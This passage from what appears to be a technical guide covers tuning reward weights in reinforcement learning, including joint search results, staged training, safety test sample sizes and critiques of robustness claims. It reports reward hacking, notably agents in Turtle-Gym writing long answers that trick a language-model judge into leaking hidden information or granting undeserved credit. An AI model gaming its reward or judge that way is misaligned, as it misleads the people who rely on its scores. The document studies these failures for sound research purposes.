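Dierkes and colleagues then used a search program, DEHB, to tune the reward weights and learning hyperparameters together. DEHB trains many configurations for a ninth of the full number of steps, the most promising ones for a third, and only the best for the full number. It creates new configurations by combining good ones, and scores each configuration by its average on the outer task metric over three seeds.

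They compared this joint search with searches over only the reward weights or only the learning hyperparameters, using the same amount of training for each. They repeated every search five times and retrained the best settings from each search with ten new seeds. The table shows median results, and lower landing times are better.

| Task and algorithm | Default settings | Reward tuned | Algorithm tuned | Both tuned |
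|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing time, PPO | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |
| Landing time, SAC | 208 | 175 | 194 | 177 |
| Distance walked by a four-legged robot, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Distance walked by a humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Distance walked by a humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Dirt wiped by a robot arm, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

On the humanoid, tuning the reward and the algorithm together gave results 13 to 14 per cent better than the best separate search. The gain was only 3 per cent in the wiping task, where the maximum score is 142. On the four-legged robot, tuning the algorithm alone was slightly better than tuning both, with PPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC) (8,282 compared with 8,199 for SAC).

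The main argument for joint search is that the designer doesn't know in advance whether the reward or the algorithm needs tuning. With SAC, tuning the reward helped more on the humanoid, while tuning the algorithm helped far more on the wiping task. In every row, joint search came close to the better of the two or beat it. The search method mattered less. Picking reward weights at random and using DEHB only for the learning hyperparameters still reached 5,913 on the humanoid with SAC and 134 on the wiping task.

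Each search used as much training as 133 full runs for PPO or 80 for SAC, and took between 4 and 120 hours on several processors or graphics cards. Joint search didn't need a larger budget than the separate searches. In most of the SAC experiments, it matched the best separate search after about a third of the budget. But with a slow simulator that takes 12 hours per run, 133 runs would take one machine about 67 days.

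The wiping task also shows why the search needs an outer metric. Under the default reward, a robot arm that keeps touching the table until the episode ends can earn more than one that cleans the table quickly. The jointly tuned arm wiped more dirt than the arm with only its algorithm tuned, but would have had a lower return under the default reward (127 compared with 134). A search that maximised that return would therefore have chosen the arm that wiped less dirt.

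### Penalising inconsistent policies

Dierkes and colleagues also ran searches that scored each policy by its average result minus the standard deviation across its episodes. For the humanoid with PPO, the standard deviation fell from 7 to 1 per cent of the average, and the distance walked stayed about the same. For the four-legged robot with PPO, it fell from 12 to 6 per cent, and the distance fell by less than 2 per cent. Results on the wiping task became no more consistent, and the score fell from 136 to 130.

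This penalty applies to differences between episodes of one trained policy, not between training runs, so it doesn't guard against the occasional seed that produces an unsafe agent.

### A procedure for joint tuning

The following steps combine the method of Dierkes and colleagues with checks for the failures that Booth and colleagues found.

1. Fix the task metric, the safety metric and their acceptable levels, as for a sweep, and have the search program score configurations on these metrics instead of the return.

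2. Set aside some environments for the final test, including harder ones than the search will use, such as the opposite corners in the food-and-water grid. Dierkes and colleagues tested their winners on new seeds but not in new environments.

3. List the reward and learning hyperparameters with a range for each. Dierkes and colleagues searched each reward weight from zero to the next power of ten above its default, which assumes that the default has roughly the right size. If it may not, use a wider range and space the values by ratio, as in a sweep.

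4. If the reward scale matters to the algorithm, separate it from the weights. Rescale every proposed set of weights to the same total, then multiply the whole reward by a scale that the program also searches. With SAC on the four-legged robot, joint search reached 8,199 this way and 7,625 without the separation.

5. Run the search, with at least three seeds per configuration. Make the shortest training runs long enough for a heavily penalised agent to learn something. Otherwise the program may discard a good safety penalty just because it slows early learning.

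6. Repeat the whole search from several starting seeds, because a single search may get lucky or unlucky.

7. Retrain the winners on at least ten new seeds, test them in the environments set aside in step 2, and report those scores.

8. Publish the reward weights and the learning hyperparameters as one configuration. Anyone who changes the algorithm later should check the reward again.

### Learning the task before the behaviour terms

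A designer can also change the reward during training. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, divide a robot's reward into task terms and behaviour terms, such as penalties for jerky movement and effort:

reward = (1 − w) × task terms + w × behaviour terms

In the first stage, w is 0 and the robot learns only the task. When its task reward stops improving, w rises to its final value over 200,000 steps. The algorithm stores the two parts of the reward separately, so it can recalculate the reward for old experience whenever w changes. This works only with algorithms that learn from stored experience, such as the two in the study, SAC and TD3.

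Freitag and colleagues tested final weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 with three seeds each. On four simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects, ordinary training succeeded 62.1 per cent of the time at a weight of 0.25, and staged training succeeded 97.6 per cent of the time. At 0.5, staged training did worse than at 0.25 but clearly beat ordinary training. At 0.75, both methods almost never succeeded. On a separate task with a mobile robot, staged training raised the average success rate over the three non-zero weights from 52.4 to 65.8 per cent.

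The failure at w = 0.75 probably comes from the reward itself. The robot arm's behaviour terms all penalise movement, so an arm that stays still avoids them. Moving w from 0.25 to 0.75 makes these penalties nine times larger relative to the task reward, and staying still may then be the optimal policy. The route example has the same limit. Practising before the penalty is introduced may help at a fall penalty of 400, but no training schedule can help at 600, because refusing is then optimal even for a trained agent.

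Staged training adds two settings, a switching time and a transition length, but neither needed precise tuning. In tests on five tasks, switching after 250,000 steps worked less well than switching after 500,000 or a million, but still beat ordinary training. Transitions of 0 to 200,000 steps worked about equally well. The rule for switching matters more. Freitag and colleagues also tried fixed thresholds, and on a task with a simulated fish the agent never reached two of them, so training never introduced the behaviour terms. If those terms include a safety penalty, the designer should check that the second stage began.

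The study doesn't show whether staged training works for collision penalties, because the mobile robot's reward had none. Freitag and colleagues left them out after finding that they mainly hindered exploration. An agent that first learns without a safety penalty will also practise unsafe behaviour, as it would with a Lagrange multiplier that starts near zero, so the first stage should be run in a simulator.

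### Tuning before a trial with people

When the agent interacts with people, the designer may get only one chance to set the reward. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the preparation of an algorithm for Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people to brush their teeth. The planned trial had about 72 users, and the algorithm would decide twice a day for 70 days whether to send each user a message. The team could not easily change the algorithm once the trial began.

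The task metric is brushing quality, defined as the number of seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. With so little data per user, Trella and colleagues chose a simple algorithm that considers only the immediate reward. They assumed that a message never makes the next brushing session worse, but that too many messages make people stop responding. The algorithm cannot anticipate this later loss, so they added two penalties for sending a message:

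- ξ₁ applies if the user has been brushing well and has received messages at more than about half of recent opportunities.
- ξ₂ applies to any user who has received messages at more than about 80 per cent of them.

Trella and colleagues tuned both penalties in a simulator that they built from the brushing records of 13 people. None of these people had received messages, so the team had to assume how users would respond. They created three versions of the simulator, in which the effect of later messages fell to 80 per cent, 50 per cent or zero when users received too many, and recovered if the algorithm sent fewer. For each pair of penalty values, they simulated 100 trials and measured total brushing quality, on average and for the user at the 25th percentile.

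Setting both penalties to zero gave the worst result on both measures in all three versions. The best values differed, with larger penalties doing better when too many messages did more damage. Trella and colleagues provisionally chose 100 for both, as a compromise between results for the average user and worse-off users across the three versions. If both penalties apply, they subtract 200 from the reward for sending a message, which is more than the best possible brushing score, so the message can never be worth sending.

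The simulations are limited evidence for the penalties because simulated users lost interest under exactly the conditions that triggered them, which made a penalty of this form likely to help. If real users lose interest after fewer messages, or for other reasons, the best values could be quite different. Trella and colleagues wrote their paper before the trial, so their results don't show how the penalties worked with real users. Designers in a similar position should also simulate users who don't follow the penalty's rule, and choose values that remain acceptable for those users.

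### Language models that propose weights

A language model can replace the search program or the human designer by reading the results of each training run and proposing new reward weights. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) compares a language model with a human expert. Both received the same information, including success rates, average speeds and the weights already tried, and each proposed new weights over five rounds. The language model's weights improved the agent after a single round of feedback, while large changes by the expert sometimes made the agent worse. The study used five seeds but only one expert, so it can't show how language models compare with designers in general.

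Other work finds that language models need help searching for reward weights. *ERFSL* (2026) includes a baseline in which the model revised whole reward functions. The model changed the weights in small, random steps and often raised other weights when it should have lowered the energy penalty, so it needed many rounds. The paper's method splits the weight search into smaller parts, which also keeps the prompts short. *MLREF* (2026) combines the model's proposed weights with a separate score based on correlations.

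Adjusting the weights of a reward function written by a language model doesn't always fix it. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) took two generated reward functions that had produced poor racing agents and used gradient descent, not a language model, to adjust their weights so that the functions agreed more closely with the best generated reward. Retraining with the new weights could improve performance, but the new weights were not always sufficient.

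*SUN* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.5, the most capable model in these studies, to train simulated robot arms on nine tasks with several stages, such as opening a drawer and putting an object inside. The model first writes a description of the task, which a conventional controller tests. The model may then change the reward weights and the size of the corrections that the robot learns, but not the task description or the separate check for success, so it can't improve its results by making the task easier.

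The robots succeeded 82 per cent of the time in the main experiment, but this doesn't measure the value of the model's weights, because the robots also learned from the controller's demonstrations. With the same kind of reward but no demonstrations, they never succeeded. Wang and colleagues did not report how the full system performs with fixed weights, the comparison that would isolate the model's contribution.

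Wang and colleagues also tested Eureka, a method in which the language model rewrites the whole reward function after each round. Eureka, also using GPT-5.5, averaged 18.2 per cent success in the best training round and 12.9 per cent in the final evaluation. On one task, pushing an emergency-stop button, success fell from 61 to 26 per cent. They attribute the gap to reward overfitting. Some of the gap may come from selection, since the best of up to five noisy training scores is likely to be too high.

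A designer who uses a language model for tuning should therefore give it the same training budget as an ordinary search program and test the best settings from each on new seeds and in new environments. Random search is also worth including in the comparison, because it came close to the more elaborate search in some of the experiments by Dierkes and colleagues and takes almost no work to set up.

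## What a flat sensitivity curve does and does not show about safety

If a search over reward weights ends with a value in the middle of a wide, flat sensitivity curve, small errors in that weight make little difference to the measured result. But the curve covers only what the designer measured, and a reward can produce the same wrong behaviour at every weight.

### The same wrong behaviour at every value

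An agent usually trains on a proxy, a reward function that only approximates what the designer wants (the true reward). *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of when the two conflict. In one of its examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values the rooms equally, but the proxy rewards only the attic.

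Suppose the robot has time to clean either the attic or the other two rooms, and the proxy reward is k for cleaning the attic and zero for cleaning the others. The robot chooses the attic whether k is 0.01 or 100, so the owner always gets one clean room instead of two. A sweep over k would be flat. If the task metric also measures only the attic, every value of k will get a perfect score.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) shows the same problem across learning algorithms. Agents moved around a 10-by-10 grid with a goal worth 10 and three traps worth 4 each. The traps represented errors in the reward, so a good agent would avoid them. Reaching the goal ended the episode, but an agent could collect the trap reward repeatedly. Four algorithms, including two designed to be cautious, each visited traps between 4,290 and 4,367 times in the last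 100 episodes. The counts differed by less than 2 per cent because all four algorithms maximised the same faulty reward.

### Why few proxies are safe under every policy

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of the policies under consideration in opposite orders. Otherwise, the reward functions are unhackable, and improving the proxy return can never lower the true return.

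This is much stricter than having the same optimal policy. In the route example, suppose the true fall penalty is 50 and the designer trains with a proxy reward that sets it to 100. The safe route is best under both rewards. But the risky route returns 2 under the true reward and −3 under the proxy, while refusal returns 0 under both. The two rewards therefore rank the risky route and refusal in opposite orders, which makes them hackable.

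At a proxy penalty of 60, both rewards rank the three policies in the same order, but they disagree once the agent can choose among policies at random. A mixed policy that takes the safe route on 30 per cent of trips and refuses the rest returns about 1.3 under both rewards. The risky route returns 2 under the true reward, where the penalty is 50, and 1 under the proxy, so it ranks above the mixed policy under the true reward and below it under the proxy.

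Skalse and colleagues prove that such disagreements are almost unavoidable. If the set of policies contains even a small region where all the action probabilities can vary freely, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The result also applies to the set of all nearly optimal policies and the set of all nearly deterministic ones, since both contain such regions.

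A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function has a fixed direction of improvement in the space of these frequencies. If two reward functions have different directions, however small the angle between them, some step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. For example, if one direction is north and the other is slightly east of north, a step almost due west but a little to the north moves forward along the first and backward along the second. Such a step is available if policies can vary in every direction.

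With a finite list of policies, the harmful step may not be on the list. Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies exist in this case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original theorem lacked, which is that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on a single line. But finding such a proxy takes care. If the owner values the three rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

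Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. If the proxy and the true reward rank two policies differently, but training never finds either policy, the disagreement does no harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition should instead count hacking only when the agent's true reward falls below a threshold, which is close to requiring an acceptable level on a task metric. The theorem gives designers a reason to test the trained agent directly, since agreement between the proxy and the true reward on a few policies doesn't guarantee agreement on the policy that training finds.

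### How an average hides rare accidents

A designer who looks only at a metric's average can miss a safety failure, even if the metric is correct. The following invented figures describe a delivery robot trained at five penalty weights, with a task score out of 100.

| Penalty weight | Mean task score | Accidents per 10,000 trips | Chance of no accident in 500 test trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.1 | 2 | 90% |
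| 50 | 94.0 | 3 | 86% |
| 20 | 94.8 | 6 | 74% |
| 10 | 95.3 | 11 | 58% |
| 5 | 95.6 | 20 | 37% |

The mean score stays within 3 per cent while the accident rate rises tenfold. The score is highest at the most dangerous weight because the robot drives faster. Even if each trip with an accident scored zero, the accidents would hardly show in the mean, since twenty in 10,000 trips would lower it by only about 0.2 points.

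A separate safety metric would reveal the trend only with enough trips. With 500 trips per weight, the most dangerous robot has a 37 per cent chance of having no safety incidents.

### How many test episodes are enough

If an agent has an accident on a fraction p of its trips, and the trips are independent, its chance of completing n trips without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be at most 5 per cent when p = 0.001:

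0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The agent therefore needs about 3,000 trips without an accident. For other low accident rates, dividing 3 by the rate gives a close estimate of the number of trips needed, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trips without an accident.

This test often rejects agents that are safe enough. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 has only a 22 per cent chance of passing, and one at 1 in 10,000 has a 74 per cent chance. A longer test can allow some accidents. About 4,740 trips with at most one accident, or 6,300 with at most two, also exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000. The designer should choose the length and the number of allowed accidents beforehand, because extending a failed test gives an unsafe agent another chance to pass.

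A sweep needs more trips per agent because it tests several agents. If five agents all have a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one completes 3,000 clean trips. Requiring about 4,600 clean trips from each agent lowers that chance to 5 per cent. Comparing penalties takes even more trips, about 23,500 at each penalty for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1 and 2 in 1,000.

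These numbers apply to one trained agent under the test conditions, so the designer still needs to test agents trained with many seeds. A million clean trips in a simulator without children or wet floors are no evidence that the agent is safe around either.

### A weight that discounts uncertain rewards

Singha proposes reducing the appeal of an action when there is disagreement about its value. Five estimators predict each action's value, and three simulated annotators rate its reward. The agent then compares actions by

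score = μ / (1 + λ·(σ_m + σ_h)/2)

Here μ is the mean of the five predictions, σ_m is their standard deviation, and σ_h is the standard deviation of the annotators' ratings. The weight λ controls how strongly disagreement counts against an action.

Below λ = 2, agents occasionally returned to reward hacking. At λ = 5, they consistently avoided the traps. Above λ = 10, they became over-cautious, explored less and earned lower returns. A simple calculation shows how both failures can arise. Suppose a trap has a mean value of 4, the goal has a mean value of 10, and an action with no uncertainty is worth 2. If σ_m and σ_h average 0.6 for both the trap and the goal, the trap scores higher than the action with no uncertainty when λ is below 1.7. When λ is above 6.7, even the goal scores lower than that action.

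The reported results suggest a working range somewhere between 2 and 10, but the evidence for either endpoint is weak. The sensitivity analysis describes the outcomes without giving numbers for each weight. Elsewhere, the paper lists only 1, 2 and 5 as tested values. The main experiments all use 2, the value below which hacking reappears.

Over-caution may also begin earlier than reported. At λ = 2, the agent's true return on the small grid averages −4.0, which is what it would get by walking for all 40 steps at −0.1 each without reaching the goal. Going straight to the goal would return about 9. However, the agent's observed return is 9.1, which suggests that it does reach the goal, and Singha does not explain the conflict. On the larger grid, the method cut trap visits by 93.6 per cent compared with DQN, but its mean reward was 1.23, while going straight to the goal would give about 8.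 Some of the reduction in trap visits may therefore come from the agent doing little.

The method also depends on disagreement occurring where the reward is wrong. Singha programmed one annotator to be much less consistent at the traps than elsewhere. If all the annotators had made the same mistake and the estimators had agreed, the trap would have kept its score of 4 at every λ, and the sensitivity curve would have been flat because λ had no effect on the error.

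The formula also raises negative scores when an action is uncertain. Dividing −10 by 4 gives −2.5, so an uncertain action with a predicted value of −10 can look better than a certain one worth −3. Raising λ therefore makes uncertainty more attractive for a heavily penalised action. A designer who combines this formula with safety penalties would need to change it so that uncertainty always lowers the score.

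### Whether a range found on a small model holds for a larger one

Designers often tune on a small model or a short run to save computing time. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tested this shortcut for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They varied the learning rate and β, which controls how closely the model stays to its starting point, on five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

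Good settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes or training datasets, and the ranking of settings sometimes changed sharply between neighbouring sizes. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best setting would beat the worst in about 84.5 per cent of comparisons, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO. Two language models judged the answers. Their rankings of the settings largely agreed for the larger models but had a rank correlation of −0.27 for the smallest.

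Mahadik and colleagues found that runs gave useful information about the final ranking of settings after roughly 20 to 30 per cent of training. But the loss on held-out preference pairs was a poor guide. On a scale where 0 is the best setting and 1 the worst, choosing the setting with the lowest loss gave an average of 0.62 on conversation tests.

Evidence from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text, is mixed. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes maximal update parametrisation, a way of setting up networks that lets developers carry learning rates from small models to wider ones. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) finds that the best settings for short training runs need adjusting for long ones. Both papers are indirect evidence about reward weights because they deal with learning hyperparameters.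 The evidence on β in DPO is also indirect because, although β is closer to a penalty weight, DPO is not reinforcement learning.

A reward weight can also fail at larger scale because a more capable agent may find policies that a smaller one missed. Suppose the larger agent in the route example finds a two-step shortcut with a 3 per cent chance of a fall. The shortcut returns 8.7 − 0.03P, so the safe route is now optimal only for penalties between 190 and 490, rather than between 23.3 and 490. With a penalty of 50, the smaller agent would take the safe route, but the larger one would take the shortcut and fall three times as often.

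Longer training can also make a working range fail. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which the proxy and true rewards first rose together, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A sweep that ended before the collapse would have found a range that stopped working with more training. Small models and short runs are therefore useful for discarding bad values, but the designer should retest the chosen value and both ends of its range at full model size and training length.

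### Six questions about a claim of robustness

| What to check | Question for the study | Convincing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | What stayed stable? | Separate measures of the task and of harm, neither computed from the reward |
| Range | Did any tested value fail? | Failures at both ends, and a result with the weight set to zero |
| Seeds | How much do repeated training runs vary? | Enough runs to tell a stable result from a harmful change |
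| Retuning | What else changed with the weight? | Fixed learning hyperparameters, or the same tuning budget at every value |
| Worst case | What happened in the worst runs and episodes? | Individual runs, and enough episodes to detect rare accidents |
| Unseen environments | Does the range hold outside the tuning task? | The same range tested on new tasks, including those where the reward is easiest to exploit |

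A study that meets only five of these six conditions can miss a serious failure that testing the sixth would reveal. Its claim may still be true, but a designer can rely on it in fewer situations.

### Applying the questions to a claim about proactive agents

*Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to gather information before answering a user. The paper's sweep uses Function-Gym, a task in which the agent has 15 turns to work out a hidden formula. It can query the formula with different inputs or submit an answer for the user to check.

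An agent that keeps guessing may eventually succeed, but it wastes the user's time. One penalty therefore applies whenever the agent involves the user on two turns in a row. Another applies when an unsuccessful attempt ends before using all its turns, often because the agent has spent too long thinking. Yao and colleagues tested three weights for each penalty and report stable performance over a tenfold range. The table gives their results for the first penalty and for a model trained without either penalty.

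| Penalty for consecutive answers | Correct on the first answer | Solved by the end | Actions that involve the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 24.4% | 73.1% | 24.2% |
| 0.002 (default) | 26.9% | 69.2% | 21.5% |
| 0.005 | 23.1% | 66.7% | 20.6% |
| Neither penalty | 33.3% | 71.8% | 37.6% |

The metrics are well chosen. Removing both penalties hardly changes the share of tasks solved but raises the share of actions that involve the user by three-quarters, so someone who measured only success would have concluded that the penalties did nothing. Increasing the penalty also changes behavior in the intended direction, with fewer demands on the user and slightly fewer solved tasks.

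The range is less convincing because no tested value failed. A correct answer earns 1, while the largest penalty tested can subtract at most 0.07 over 15 turns. A sweep up to 0.1, where the total penalty could exceed the reward for a correct answer, would be more likely to reveal an upper limit. The model without penalties lacks both, so it does not show the effect of setting only one weight to zero. GRPO may also explain some of the stability, since its normalisation cancels a penalty's weight in groups where every attempt fails and only that penalty varies.

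Yao and colleagues don't report the number of seeds or any error bars for the sweep. The percentages in the table match whole numbers of tasks out of 78. If there were 78 test tasks, the gap between 73.1 and 66.7 per cent is five tasks, and sampling error alone gives each score a margin of about 10 points either way. The sweep therefore can't distinguish a stable success rate from a moderate decline. For the second penalty, the share of tasks solved within two answers ranged from 52.6 to 62.8 per cent, which is also hard to interpret without repeated runs.

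They used the same training configuration for all their reinforcement learning methods, but do not say whether they retuned anything during the sweep. They changed one weight at a time, so the results don't cover failures that occur only when both weights change. They kept a third penalty, for running out of space on the first turn, fixed at 0.5. The reported figures are averages, so a few users who receive far more requests than the rest would not show up.

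The choice of environment is the biggest limitation. The sweep covers one 4-billion-parameter model on Function-Gym, where fixed rules check the answers in both training and testing. Yao and colleagues saw reward hacking most clearly in Turtle-Gym, a puzzle task in which a language model judges the answers. There, agents learned to write long answers that confused the judge into revealing hidden information or giving undeserved credit. Their method reduced the problem, but agents trained with it still received only 57.5 per cent of their training reward under a different judge. They did not vary the penalty weights on Turtle-Gym, so the tenfold range was tested only on a task without a language-model judge.
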